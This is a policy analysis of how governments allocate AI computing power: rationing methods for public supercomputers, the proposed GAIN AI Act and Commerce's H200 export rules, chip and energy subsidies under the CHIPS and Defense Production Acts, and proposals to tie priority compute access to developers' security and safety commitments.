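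In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected sites to start operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027. Even on that schedule, the first would open in the second half of 2028. The winners also have to get accelerators, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help them do so, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. A letter of intent doesn't normally oblige a company to deliver, let alone to deliver ahead of its other customers.

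### How other countries do it

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free computing time contributed by federal agencies and technology companies. The CREATE AI Act would establish the resource in law, and a House committee has approved the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the service lacks a firm legal basis of its own.

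President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform on the national laboratories' supercomputers and use it for scientific problems that the department has chosen.

Britain's AI Research Resource is closer to the European model, but smaller. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. They provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year, roughly two-thirds of what one training run at the Californian threshold would need. The government announced in 2025 that it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

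India mostly subsidises time on machines that private companies own. By late 2025 the IndiaAI Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees (some 75 US cents) an hour. At that price, 50,000 GPU-hours cost less than $40,000, about a quarter of the $150,000 estimated above.

Several Chinese cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers in July 2025. Economists object to giving people goods instead of money, and vouchers meet that objection by letting companies choose their supplier. But vouchers don't add accelerators, so if the local data centres are already full, the vouchers mostly help companies outbid one another, and some of the subsidy goes to the data centres' owners.

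### Five ways to ration

When more people want time on a free computer than it can serve, somebody has to choose who gets it. Public schemes mostly choose by arrival order, expert review, official priorities or price. A lottery is another option.

| Method | Speed | Who tends to benefit | How applicants can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | Days | Those who hear first and are ready | Apply early, or split one project into several |
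| Expert review | Weeks to months | Those with a track record and time to write | Exaggerate the benefits or the hours needed |
| Official priority | Days, once the list exists | Fields and companies that officials favour | Lobby, or relabel the project |
| Price | Immediate | Those with the most money | Claim a discount meant for somebody else, or resell the time |
| Lottery | Days | Nobody in particular | Enter several times |

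First come, first served works well for small grants because a bad Playground project wastes only 5,000 hours, and an expert panel might cost more than it saved. It works less well once the machine is full, because the first companies to apply hold all the time and a better project that applies a week later gets nothing until a grant ends.

Applicants can also exploit the boundary between two methods. A company that needs 150,000 GPU-hours is supposed to apply for Large Scale, where a panel judges the project's merit. Three related companies could instead each request a Fast Lane grant and get the same total without that review. EuroHPC could prevent this by counting applications from the same owner together.

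Expert review makes more sense for a grant worth millions, but applicants who know that a panel may cut their request have a reason to ask for more than they need. EuroHPC's monthly limits help by stopping any one project from taking over a machine, whatever its total grant. Taking back each month's unused hours would further discourage inflated requests, but it would hurt teams whose work comes in bursts.

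Giving priority to applicants whom officials favour is the only one of the five methods that lets a government pursue a specific goal, such as better medical models or defences against cyberattacks. It also depends most on officials' judgement, a risk that EuroHPC limits by giving priority to winners of earlier EU competitions, which at least had published rules.

Charging for computer time is the best protection against waste, because few companies pay for accelerators and leave them idle. But a public computer that charged the market rate would serve the same customers as a commercial cloud. India's discount is a compromise, because users still pay enough to think about how many hours they need, and many more can afford to use the computers.

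A lottery is a better way to distribute computing time than an equal split. Suppose 100 sound projects apply for a share of 2.4 million GPU-hours. An equal split gives each project 24,000, which is too little to train a useful model from scratch. A lottery with ten winners gives each winner 240,000. Some research funders, including the British Academy, already use lotteries to choose among proposals that reviewers have judged good enough.

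A lottery would also help provide the missing evidence on results. Winners and losers would differ mainly by chance, so EuroHPC could compare the two groups a year later to see how much difference the computing time had made.

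## Can a government make chip sellers serve domestic buyers first?

A government can also use export law to get its own companies more chips by barring sellers from shipping accelerators abroad while domestic buyers are waiting. The most detailed attempt is the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) proposed in September 2025. Congress has not passed it, but the Commerce Department has applied a similar test to some sales to China since January 2026.

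### What the seller has to certify

The US Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a seller to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before sending an advanced AI chip to a company in a "country of concern". The seller would also need a licence if the company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in such a country, so the rule would cover chips sent to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. Six senators introduced the Act as a separate bill in November 2025.

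The seller would have to certify four things in its application:

- **It offered the chips to Americans first.** This is the right of first refusal. The seller must publish a notice and give US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. It must then prefer any US buyer that wants some or all of them and takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of its request.
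- **It has no backlog of US requests** for the same chip, or for a comparable one that depends on a similar production process or supply.
- **It cannot reasonably foresee** that the export will cause a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for US buyers, in the following 12 months.
- **It isn't giving foreign buyers better prices or terms** than it gives Americans.

The bureau must refuse an application without this certificate. It can also refuse an application with the certificate, because the bill doesn't require it to approve any.

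A seller has a backlog if it cannot fill a documented US request, with a quantity, price and delivery date, within "commercially standard" lead times. Under a literal reading, a single request that the seller cannot fill in that time counts as a backlog.

The bill covers chips designed or marketed for data centres that exceed certain thresholds for processing power, memory bandwidth or connection speed. The memory threshold matters because Nvidia designed its H20 for China with little processing power but fast memory. The countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo and a few others, about two dozen including China and Russia.

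The bill would exempt chips that a company makes only for its own use. It would also let "trusted" US companies send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence, as long as they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. This might help explain Microsoft's support for the bill, which Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported.

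Officials may not choose among US buyers. If a cloud company and a university both want the chips, the seller decides who gets them.

### How the three versions differ

Banks and Warren first proposed the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Representative John Moolenaar followed in October with the US House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The later bills are less strict with sellers.

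| | September amendment | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | To all countries except those on three lists of favoured partners | To countries of concern and companies based there | Same as the House bill |
| Public notice | Must give the price and quantity | Commerce decides the contents | Seller can keep prices, terms and customers' names private |
| Terms for the US buyer | Same as the foreign buyer's | Same as those offered | Not stated |
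| Future backlogs | Seller "cannot foresee" one, with no time limit | Seller cannot reasonably foresee one within 12 months | Same as the House bill |
| Several US buyers | Commerce sets a procedure that lets small requests be combined | Officials may not choose | Officials may not choose |

The amendment also defined countries of concern differently. It included any country that, in the view of the Director of National Intelligence, hosted or intended to host a military or intelligence facility linked to a state under a comprehensive US arms embargo.

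Its preamble named small businesses, startups and universities among those it was meant to help. A public portal and combined requests would have given them a practical way to compete for a large shipment. The later bills allow small requests but drop both features, so the seller's biggest American customers would probably gain most.

### Following one shipment

Suppose the Senate bill is in force and an American designer agrees to sell 10,000 accelerators to a cloud company in Shanghai. The designer publishes a notice and waits three weeks. On the last day, a startup in Texas asks for 4,000. The startup then has another three weeks to take material steps, such as signing a contract or paying a deposit. The designer may therefore have to wait six weeks before applying for a licence. The exports it can then apply for depend on what happens in those weeks and on its other orders.

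| What happens | Sold to the startup | Available for export |
|---|---|---|
| No US buyer responds | 0 | 10,000 |
| The startup buys 4,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| The startup asks but takes no further step | 0 | 10,000 |
| The startup buys 4,000, but another US order for a similar chip is late | 4,000 | 0 |

In the last case, the designer cannot export the remaining 6,000, even though no American responded to the notice for them, because the backlog condition covers the seller's whole order book and not only the shipment subject to the right of first refusal. In a serious shortage, the backlog condition would account for most of the blocked exports, and the Act would come close to an export ban.

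A buyer could abuse the procedure in several ways. A competitor of the Shanghai company could request all 10,000 accelerators just to delay the sale. Commerce would have to write rules on bad-faith requests, but these would be hard to apply to a company that could plausibly use the chips. A buyer could also order more than it needed from several sellers, creating backlogs that would disappear when it cancelled. Because the Senate text doesn't state that an American buyer must match the foreign offer, a buyer might try to bargain down the price.

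The seller has options too. It could publish a vague notice that attracted no interest, avoid accepting formal orders that it expected to fill late, or quote longer delivery times to everybody. If the whole industry took a year to deliver, a one-year wait might count as "commercially standard", in which case a buyer who waited that long would not be part of a backlog.

American buyers would be the obvious people to report such tricks, but they may prefer not to. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as saying that AI companies avoided speaking about the Act because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line."

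### Defeat in Congress, then a similar rule

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9, 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no such provision, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Act.

Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, lobbied against the Act. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was better than limiting sales. Negotiators dropped the Act after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). The president signed the defence bill without it on December 18.

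Four weeks later the administration adopted part of the idea. Commerce had normally refused to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider these sales case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- exports will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
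- they will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users;
- total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in processing power, will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since launch.

If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could therefore send up to 500,000 to China. The rule doesn't give American buyers a right of first refusal, so Nvidia doesn't have to advertise the chips or sell them to an American who wants them.

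The first condition is stricter on paper than the GAIN AI Act, because it covers all of the exporter's advanced chips and not only comparable ones, but it appears less strict in practice. The US government has licensed some H200 sales despite the shortages of 2026. Either those sales delayed nobody, or officials accepted a generous reading of "normal lead times". The bureau plans to check certificates routinely, but it would need to know a lot about Nvidia's orders and TSMC's production schedule to disprove one.

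### Do American buyers wait behind Chinese ones?

The September amendment claimed that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips, while exports took up production capacity that could have served them. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the same argument to Transformer. He said demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, so every chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, especially in the United States.

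Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, seemed to confirm the shortage in 2025 when he told investors that "the buzz is, everything is sold out". The company later said that chip sales were different from cloud rentals, and that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the Act, was unconvinced because the chips used the same components and factories.

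Another CSIS publication, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, took Nvidia's side. In it, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the Act a solution to a problem that did not exist. He quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

That forecast now looks wrong. Memory, advanced wafers and packaging are all scarce as of autumn 2026, so American buyers are almost certainly waiting for some accelerators.

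It is much less clear that they are waiting because of China. Khawam reports that Commerce's 50% cap could allow China to buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, these would be worth:

900,000 × $30,000 = $27 billion

Nvidia's data-centre sales reached that amount about every three weeks in autumn 2026, so giving all those chips to Americans would shorten the overall queue only slightly. For a single developer, though, 900,000 H200s is an enormous number. Each H200 carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for a total of 5.4 million stacks. If newer accelerators could use the same memory, that would be enough for 675,000 of them at eight stacks each.

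Actual exports have been smaller, because the Chinese government told companies not to buy the H20 and later to pause their H200 orders. A rule that puts American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers has little effect when Chinese companies aren't buying. The case for the Act would be stronger if Beijing lifted its restrictions during a shortage.

Critics also argued that chips were the wrong bottleneck to address. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted executives at Amazon and Microsoft who said they were short of power or space. Power remained scarce in 2026, but a company with a powered building still needs accelerators. The Act doesn't require a US buyer to show that it has enough power to use the chips.

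### Would the Act weaken American chipmakers?

Brookings warned that a right of first refusal would push down prices. A foreign company has less reason to negotiate if an American buyer can take the chips at the last minute, and foreign competitors would learn about pending deals from public notices. This worry is sensible when sellers are struggling to find customers, but weaker in a shortage, when the American buyer pays Nvidia for the chips and others are ready to bid. The Senate bill also lets sellers keep prices and customers' names private, which removes much of the useful information from the notices.

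Howell expected the Act's extra paperwork to slow deliveries to American customers as well as foreign ones. This objection applies more strongly to the September wording, which would have required licences for much of the world. Under the later bills, domestic sales need no licence, so paperwork would mainly delay exports to countries of concern.

The claim that the Act would hand China's market to Huawei is hard to assess because Beijing was already favouring domestic chips while Nvidia had permission to sell there. But a backlog test that blocked sales to China whenever American orders ran late would make Nvidia a less reliable supplier and give Chinese customers another reason to switch.

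Brookings's strongest objection is to the vague wording. A seller would have to predict its backlog a year ahead, and a delay at TSMC or SK Hynix could make the prediction wrong. Officials would then judge it with hindsight. The seller's statements to investors also count as evidence. A company that warned shareholders of tight supply would struggle to certify that it foresaw no backlog, so in 2026 a cautious lawyer might have advised Nvidia not to apply.

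Howell is largely right to call the Act protectionist, since it would favour American buyers even for chips that posed no particular security risk, as its supporters intended. The preference could also conflict with world trade law.

### Ordering a queue and refusing a buyer

The GAIN AI Act gives domestic buyers priority, whereas most chip export controls deny chips to an adversary whether or not anyone at home wants them. If American demand collapsed, the Act would no longer block exports because sellers could easily sign its certificate, but an ordinary ban still would. In a shortage the two can have the same result, which helps explain why many of the same politicians support both.

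The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, limited chip exports to most countries outside a small group of close allies and banned exports to China and Russia. These limits applied whether or not an American customer was waiting for the chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply in May.

Commerce's interim rule of November 2026 addresses remote use of chips, which the GAIN AI Act would largely not have covered. A Chinese developer can rent accelerators in another country without importing any, and if a local company owns the data centre, the later GAIN bills would not require a certificate. The new rule tightens control of sales to such third-party data centres, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It limits where Chinese companies can rent computing power but does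 not give American buyers priority.

Congress has also moved towards denying advanced chips to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the final text of the new defence bill includes three chip measures and could pass within days. The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect smuggled chips, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to get chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act aims to block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

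The April version of the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps a trace of the GAIN AI Act. Before approving exports of less powerful chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce Americans' supply of chips, or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory. The government, rather than the seller, would judge domestic supply. But if Commerce refused a licence, American buyers would still have no right to the chips, and Nvidia could sell them to a customer in Europe or the Gulf.

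## How do subsidies and ownership stakes steer who builds?

Export rules mostly redirect chips that companies already make. Public money can change how many they make, because a company will build a fab, a memory plant or a data centre only if it expects to earn back the cost. Governments have seven main ways to change that expectation.

| Incentive | How it changes the decision | Who can use it most easily |
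|---|---|---|
| Grant | Cuts the cost of building | Companies with a project ready and staff to negotiate |
| Tax credit | Returns a fixed share of the cost once the plant opens | Companies that can pay for construction first |
| Loan or guarantee | Lowers the interest rate, or persuades a bank to lend at all | Companies with steady income; a guarantee can also help a newcomer |
| Purchase commitment | Reduces the risk that nobody buys the output | Companies with a working product but few customers |
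| Equity stake | Provides cash the company need not repay, but dilutes its other owners | Companies short of cash that the government wants to keep alive |
| Tariff exemption | Spares companies that build at home a tax on imports | Companies that import a lot |
| Faster permits | Brings forward the first income | Companies that already have land and money |

### How a promise to buy can get a plant built

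Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion plant for high-bandwidth memory (the figures are invented). The plant could make 10 million stacks a year for five years. Each stack sells for $500 and costs $200 to make, which leaves $300 towards the cost of the plant. The company sees an even chance that it will sell everything or that an AI slump will cut sales to 3 million a year. Leaving out interest and changes in price, the plant would earn:

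Strong demand: 10 million × $300 × 5 = $15 billion

Weak demand: 3 million × $300 × 5 = $4.5 billion

The average is $9.75 billion, slightly less than the plant costs, so the company doesn't build it.

If the government promised to buy up to 4 million unsold stacks a year at $500, the plant would sell 7 million a year in a slump and earn $10.5 billion, enough to cover its cost. That would give the company a good reason to build and a bank a good reason to lend.

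The government pays nothing if demand is strong, but in a slump it pays $10 billion for 20 million stacks. If it recovers half of that by using or reselling them, it loses $5 billion.

| Support | Company's result, strong demand | Company's result, weak demand | Public cost, strong demand | Public cost, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$5 billion | −$5.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $250 million grant | +$5.25 billion | −$5.25 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
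| $5.5 billion grant | +$10.5 billion | 0 | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Purchase commitment | +$5 billion | +$0.5 billion | 0 | $5 billion |

The small grant lets the company break even on average, but a cautious board might still refuse to risk losing $5.25 billion. The large grant removes that risk, but the government pays it even if demand booms.

A purchase commitment requires the government to pay even in a slump, when memory is worth least, and a company with a guaranteed buyer may not try very hard to find others. In 2026 a commitment would add little for an established memory maker such as SK Hynix, whose customers already sign five-year contracts and pay deposits. It could do more for a newcomer that no cloud company will order from in advance.

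### CHIPS Act grants and the tax credit

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. About two-thirds of that, $25.4 billion, went into grants for four companies.

| Company | Grant | Planned US investment at the time of the award | Grant as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.86 billion | Nearly $90 billion by 2030 | 9% |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10% |
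| Micron | $6.17 billion | $125 billion over about 20 years | 5% |
| Samsung | $4.75 billion | $37 billion | 13% |

Commerce pays each award in instalments as the company meets construction and production milestones. For ten years, the company may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or another country of concern. If it does, Commerce can reclaim the whole award. Recipients may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and those awarded more than $150 million also agreed to share part of any profits far above their forecasts. These terms influence where a company builds, but unlike the supply obligations that some governments attach to subsidies, they don't determine who gets the chips.

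The tax credit is probably worth more than the grants. Congress set it at 25% of the cost of a chip plant and in July 2025 raised it to 35% for plants that open from 2026. At the new rate, a company with $20 billion of qualifying spending gets $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. Officials don't choose who gets the credit, and a company with no taxable profit can take it as cash. But construction has to start by the end of 2026, which favours companies that already have a site and a design.

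### The government becomes a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in unpaid awards to Intel into 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, at $20.47 each. The awards comprised $5.7 billion that Commerce still owed Intel under its main grant and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, the military chip programme.

The conversion therefore added almost nothing to the public money already promised, but Intel got the $5.7 billion sooner and with fewer conditions. Commerce dropped the project milestones, the profit-sharing and some of its rights to reclaim money, but kept limits on buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

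Taxpayers gain from the government's stake in Intel if the share price rises. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it cannot use the stake to order Intel to build a particular fab. Its strongest influence is over a sale of the factories. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which could make such a sale expensive for the other shareholders.

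The US government's stake in Intel may reassure customers that the government will not let Intel's fabs close. It also gives the government a financial reason to favour Intel over TSMC or Samsung when awarding contracts or setting tariffs.

### A tariff that spares American data centres

On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, startups, research and public agencies, among other uses. Assuming an H200 is priced at $30,000, an importer pays $7,500 if the chip enters the country for testing on its way to China, but nothing if it is bound for a data centre in Ohio.

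The exemption protects companies that build data centres in the United States from higher chip costs. It gives them no reason to buy American-made chips, because imported ones stay duty-free.

A trade agreement with Taiwan, announced the next day, links tariff relief to factories instead. While a Taiwanese company builds a US plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. The exemption is worth only as much as the tariff it avoids. The January proclamation left most chips untaxed but raised the possibility of a broader tariff later, which may influence investment more than the current one.

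### Title III of the Defense Production Act

Title III lets the president pay for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Before using section 303, which covers everything except loans and guarantees, he must make three findings in writing under the U.S. Code, and he cannot delegate them:

- the item is essential to the national defence;
- US industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without his action;
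- the proposed support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The President must also notify the Senate and House committees that oversee the Act about the shortfall. If total support for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must wait 30 days after notifying them and obtain an Act of Congress. Loans above that threshold require only the notice and the wait.

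The $50 million limit is half a percent of the cost of a $10 billion plant. Congress has raised the limit for chips before, allowing up to $106 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003 for electronics that can withstand radiation.

The president can waive the findings, the notices and the limit during a national emergency, including one he has declared himself, or if he determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents have done so "with some regularity". The House bill to renew the Act would end these waivers, but it would raise the notice threshold to $100 million and remove the requirement for an Act of Congress above that amount.

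A purchase commitment under section 303 can last ten years and include advance payments. The government may pay more than the market price only if it could not effectively increase supply on better terms, or if it needs to secure supplies from overseas. A bigger obstacle is that any contingent liability counts as an obligation against the Defense Production Act Fund, according to the U.S. Code (2021). In the memory example, the government would apparently have to set aside up to $10 billion when it signed, even though it might never pay anything.

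Title III support is also limited to businesses in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia and the United Kingdom. It could help pay for a memory plant in Idaho but not one in South Korea.

The Pentagon has also used section 303 to buy shares. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and to guarantee the company a minimum price for ten years. The statute doesn't explicitly mention equity, and some members of Congress have asked about the deal's legal basis. The House bill would keep government holdings acquired under the Act below 15% of a company. It would not affect the Intel stake, which came from CHIPS Act money.

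### What followed the April 2026 determinations

On April 20, 2026, the president issued five determinations under section 303, covering grid equipment, coal and baseload power, natural gas, petroleum, and "large-scale energy" infrastructure. The coal determination, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), mentions the "high-energy demands" of artificial intelligence. The large-scale energy determination is the broadest and covers site preparation, permitting and early-stage finance, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. Each of the five determinations makes the three findings and waives the section's requirements, which removes the $50 million limit.

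A determination doesn't provide any money, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* pointed out soon afterwards. The money came from $1 billion that Congress had set aside for the Act in July 2025, which remains available until September 30, 2027, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). By late October the Energy Department had announced the following maximum amounts:

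| Use | Up to |
|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| Oil refineries | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in California | $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Total | $742 million |

The refinery figure is from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), which said the department was still choosing recipients. The total leaves out a second high-voltage link in Alaska that the department intends to fund. These figures are ceilings on future support, so spending could be much lower.

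Two-thirds of the announced money is for coal and about 7% is for the grid project, which is the most relevant to data centres. The project's name includes "Large Load Growth", and utilities use "large load" to mean very big customers such as data centres, though the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) names no data centres. New conductors and real-time monitoring should let existing lines carry another 290 megawatts. That could power around 190,000 H100s if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, but homes, factories and military sites will use some of the power.

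Much larger sums for the grid came through other programmes. In September the Energy Department announced almost $2 billion for 31 projects that it expects to add more than 23 gigawatts of capacity (Levy and Daly, 2026, *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*). It also lent up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas, a utility with agreements that could bring up to 41 gigawatts of new demand (Walton, 2026, *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas*). The utility would save up to $33 million a year for each percentage point that the government's interest rate is below a private lender's.

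The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal year 2027, but nearly all of that depends on a separate budget bill. The Energy Department also has little time to sign new deals before the Act is expected to expire on December 11. If it does, the remaining money will still be there, but the department will have no Title III authority to commit it.

### Europe's plan for data centres

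The European Commission presented its Cloud and AI Development Act as a companion to the Chips Act 2.0. The proposal relies mainly on permits and public purchasing. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. That would require growth of about 25% a year over five years, or 17% a year over seven. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

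Member states would give data centres simpler, faster permits in "acceleration zones". A data centre that opens a year earlier starts earning a year sooner and can use its accelerators before newer ones outperform them. But builders still need electricity and chips, and the companies best placed to use a permit already have billions to spend. The Parliament's outline doesn't reserve the zones for European companies, so Amazon and Microsoft could probably build there too.

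Under the purchasing rules, by contrast, member states would carry out "sovereignty risk assessments", and a common framework would help public bodies combine their buying power. If the assessments count against providers under foreign control, European cloud companies should win more public contracts. This is weaker support than a purchase commitment because no agency promises to buy a fixed amount, so a young cloud company could not show a bank a guaranteed income.

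### Established companies and newcomers

Most of this money has gone to companies that were already large. A fab costs so much that few others can build one, and officials who have to justify an award will prefer a company that has done it before. Paying by milestone also favors large companies, because the recipient has to spend its own money first. Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, had a preliminary CHIPS award of $750 million but filed for bankruptcy in June 2025 before receiving any of it.

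Size requirements can exclude newcomers. President Trump's July 2025 order on faster federal permits for data centres targets facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, enough to run about 67,000 H100s. A startup with a new kind of accelerator and a small test cluster gets no help from it.

Newcomers do better when the government takes on risks that private investors will not. In December 2025, for example, the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers for lithography machines, in return for shares. A purchase commitment could also help a small chip designer in this way if it were large enough to persuade a foundry to reserve wafers.

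### Would the companies have built anyway?

TSMC's investment in Arizona shows why this question is hard to answer. The company announced a $12 billion plant there in May 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act passed. By the time of its CHIPS Act award in 2024, it planned to invest $65 billion. In March 2025 TSMC raised that to $165 billion without a further grant, while the president was threatening tariffs on chips. Subsidies, the tax credit, tariff threats and the AI boom could each explain part of the growth, and nobody can observe what TSMC would have done if one of them had been absent.

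Two Intel projects give clearer evidence that subsidies alone are not enough. Intel has delayed its first Ohio plant from 2025 to at least 2030, despite its CHIPS award. In 2025 it also cancelled a plant in Magdeburg, although Germany had offered about €10 billion. In both cases Intel lacked the customers to fill a new fab, a problem that a purchase commitment addresses more directly than a grant.

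The best causal evidence comes from less advanced industries. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied a British investment subsidy whose generosity in each area depended on EU rules. When those rules changed, the economists could compare areas that gained or lost eligibility for reasons unrelated to their recent prospects. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%, but only small firms expanded, while large ones took the money without doing more. Fabs are very different from ordinary British factories, but the result gives reason to doubt that a grant to a large chipmaker adds as much capacity as the company announces.

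The new energy projects raise the same doubt. The Department of Energy says its $425 million will "save" more than 14 gigawatts of coal power, or about $30 per kilowatt. A new gas plant costs well over $1,000 per kilowatt. Either keeping old plants open is a bargain, or many of them would have stayed open anyway, especially with electricity demand rising. Experts were also sceptical that the refinery money would increase output and lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). The department's claim for the Virginia grid project is easier to believe because it is mostly about timing. The department says the upgrades should take one to four years less than conventional ones.

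For leading-edge chips, subsidies have probably done more to change where companies build than how much the world produces. TSMC and the memory makers can sell nearly everything they make, so they would be expanding somewhere even without subsidies. Location still matters to a government that wants to direct the output, because the US can impose a priority order on a fab in Arizona but not on one in Taiwan.

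## Can priority access be made to depend on safety?

A government could supply compute sooner or more cheaply to AI developers that protect their models from theft, test them for dangerous abilities or serve some other public interest. Factory grants already carry similar conditions. American chipmakers that take them promise not to expand advanced production in China.

Giving responsible developers priority access to compute is different from giving compute to safety researchers, although the same policy papers often recommend both. Compute for safety research is ordinary science funding, in which a panel judges a project. To give a developer priority for being responsible, a government has to judge the whole company, including what it does on machines the government doesn't own. Britain has funded safety research on a modest scale. No government appears to have given responsible developers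 priority, though the United States came close in 2025.

### Who has argued for it

*Future of compute review*, a submission to a British government review, recommended more compute for academics, especially those working on AI safety, security and beneficial applications. It argued that whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests shape AI.

The UK's Future of Compute Review backed a national AI Research Resource but said little about how people should use it. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) proposed tiered requirements, under which small users would face no extra rules, while anyone who wanted a large amount of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review. Similarly, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that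 the US government require additional review for companies that want more compute.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a version aimed at the largest companies. Its *Special Compute Zones* describes a market failure in which each company spends too little on security. A developer that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers may fall behind rivals that spend less, while much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on the public. IFP would offer faster permits and help with financing power plants only to companies that commit to strong security, so that security would bring a commercial advantage. *Compute in America* (Datta 2025) added priority orders for gas turbines under the Defense Production Act.

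IFP's conditions are about theft. A company could meet them all and still build a model that is dangerous in its own hands.

### The American scheme that came closest

Six days before he left office, President Biden signed an executive order on building AI data centres on federal land. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each and lease them to companies through a competition. The companies would pay for everything, including the land at its market value, in return for a site and a route through federal permitting.

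Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned and the security measures they would use. Officials would weigh both, along with finances, staff, labour standards and environmental effects. The winners' leases were then to include several conditions relevant to safety:

- The company had to follow security standards for its buildings, equipment and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
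- It had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on research and on tests of models developed or run at the site.
- It had to report who was investing in the project, and exclude anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- It had to plan how to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms on equal terms.

The company had to cooperate with the tests but did not have to pass them. The order set no level of danger at which training had to stop, and it let the departments leave out terms they judged contrary to national security or the public interest. IFP thought even the security requirements were too weak to stop a capable state.

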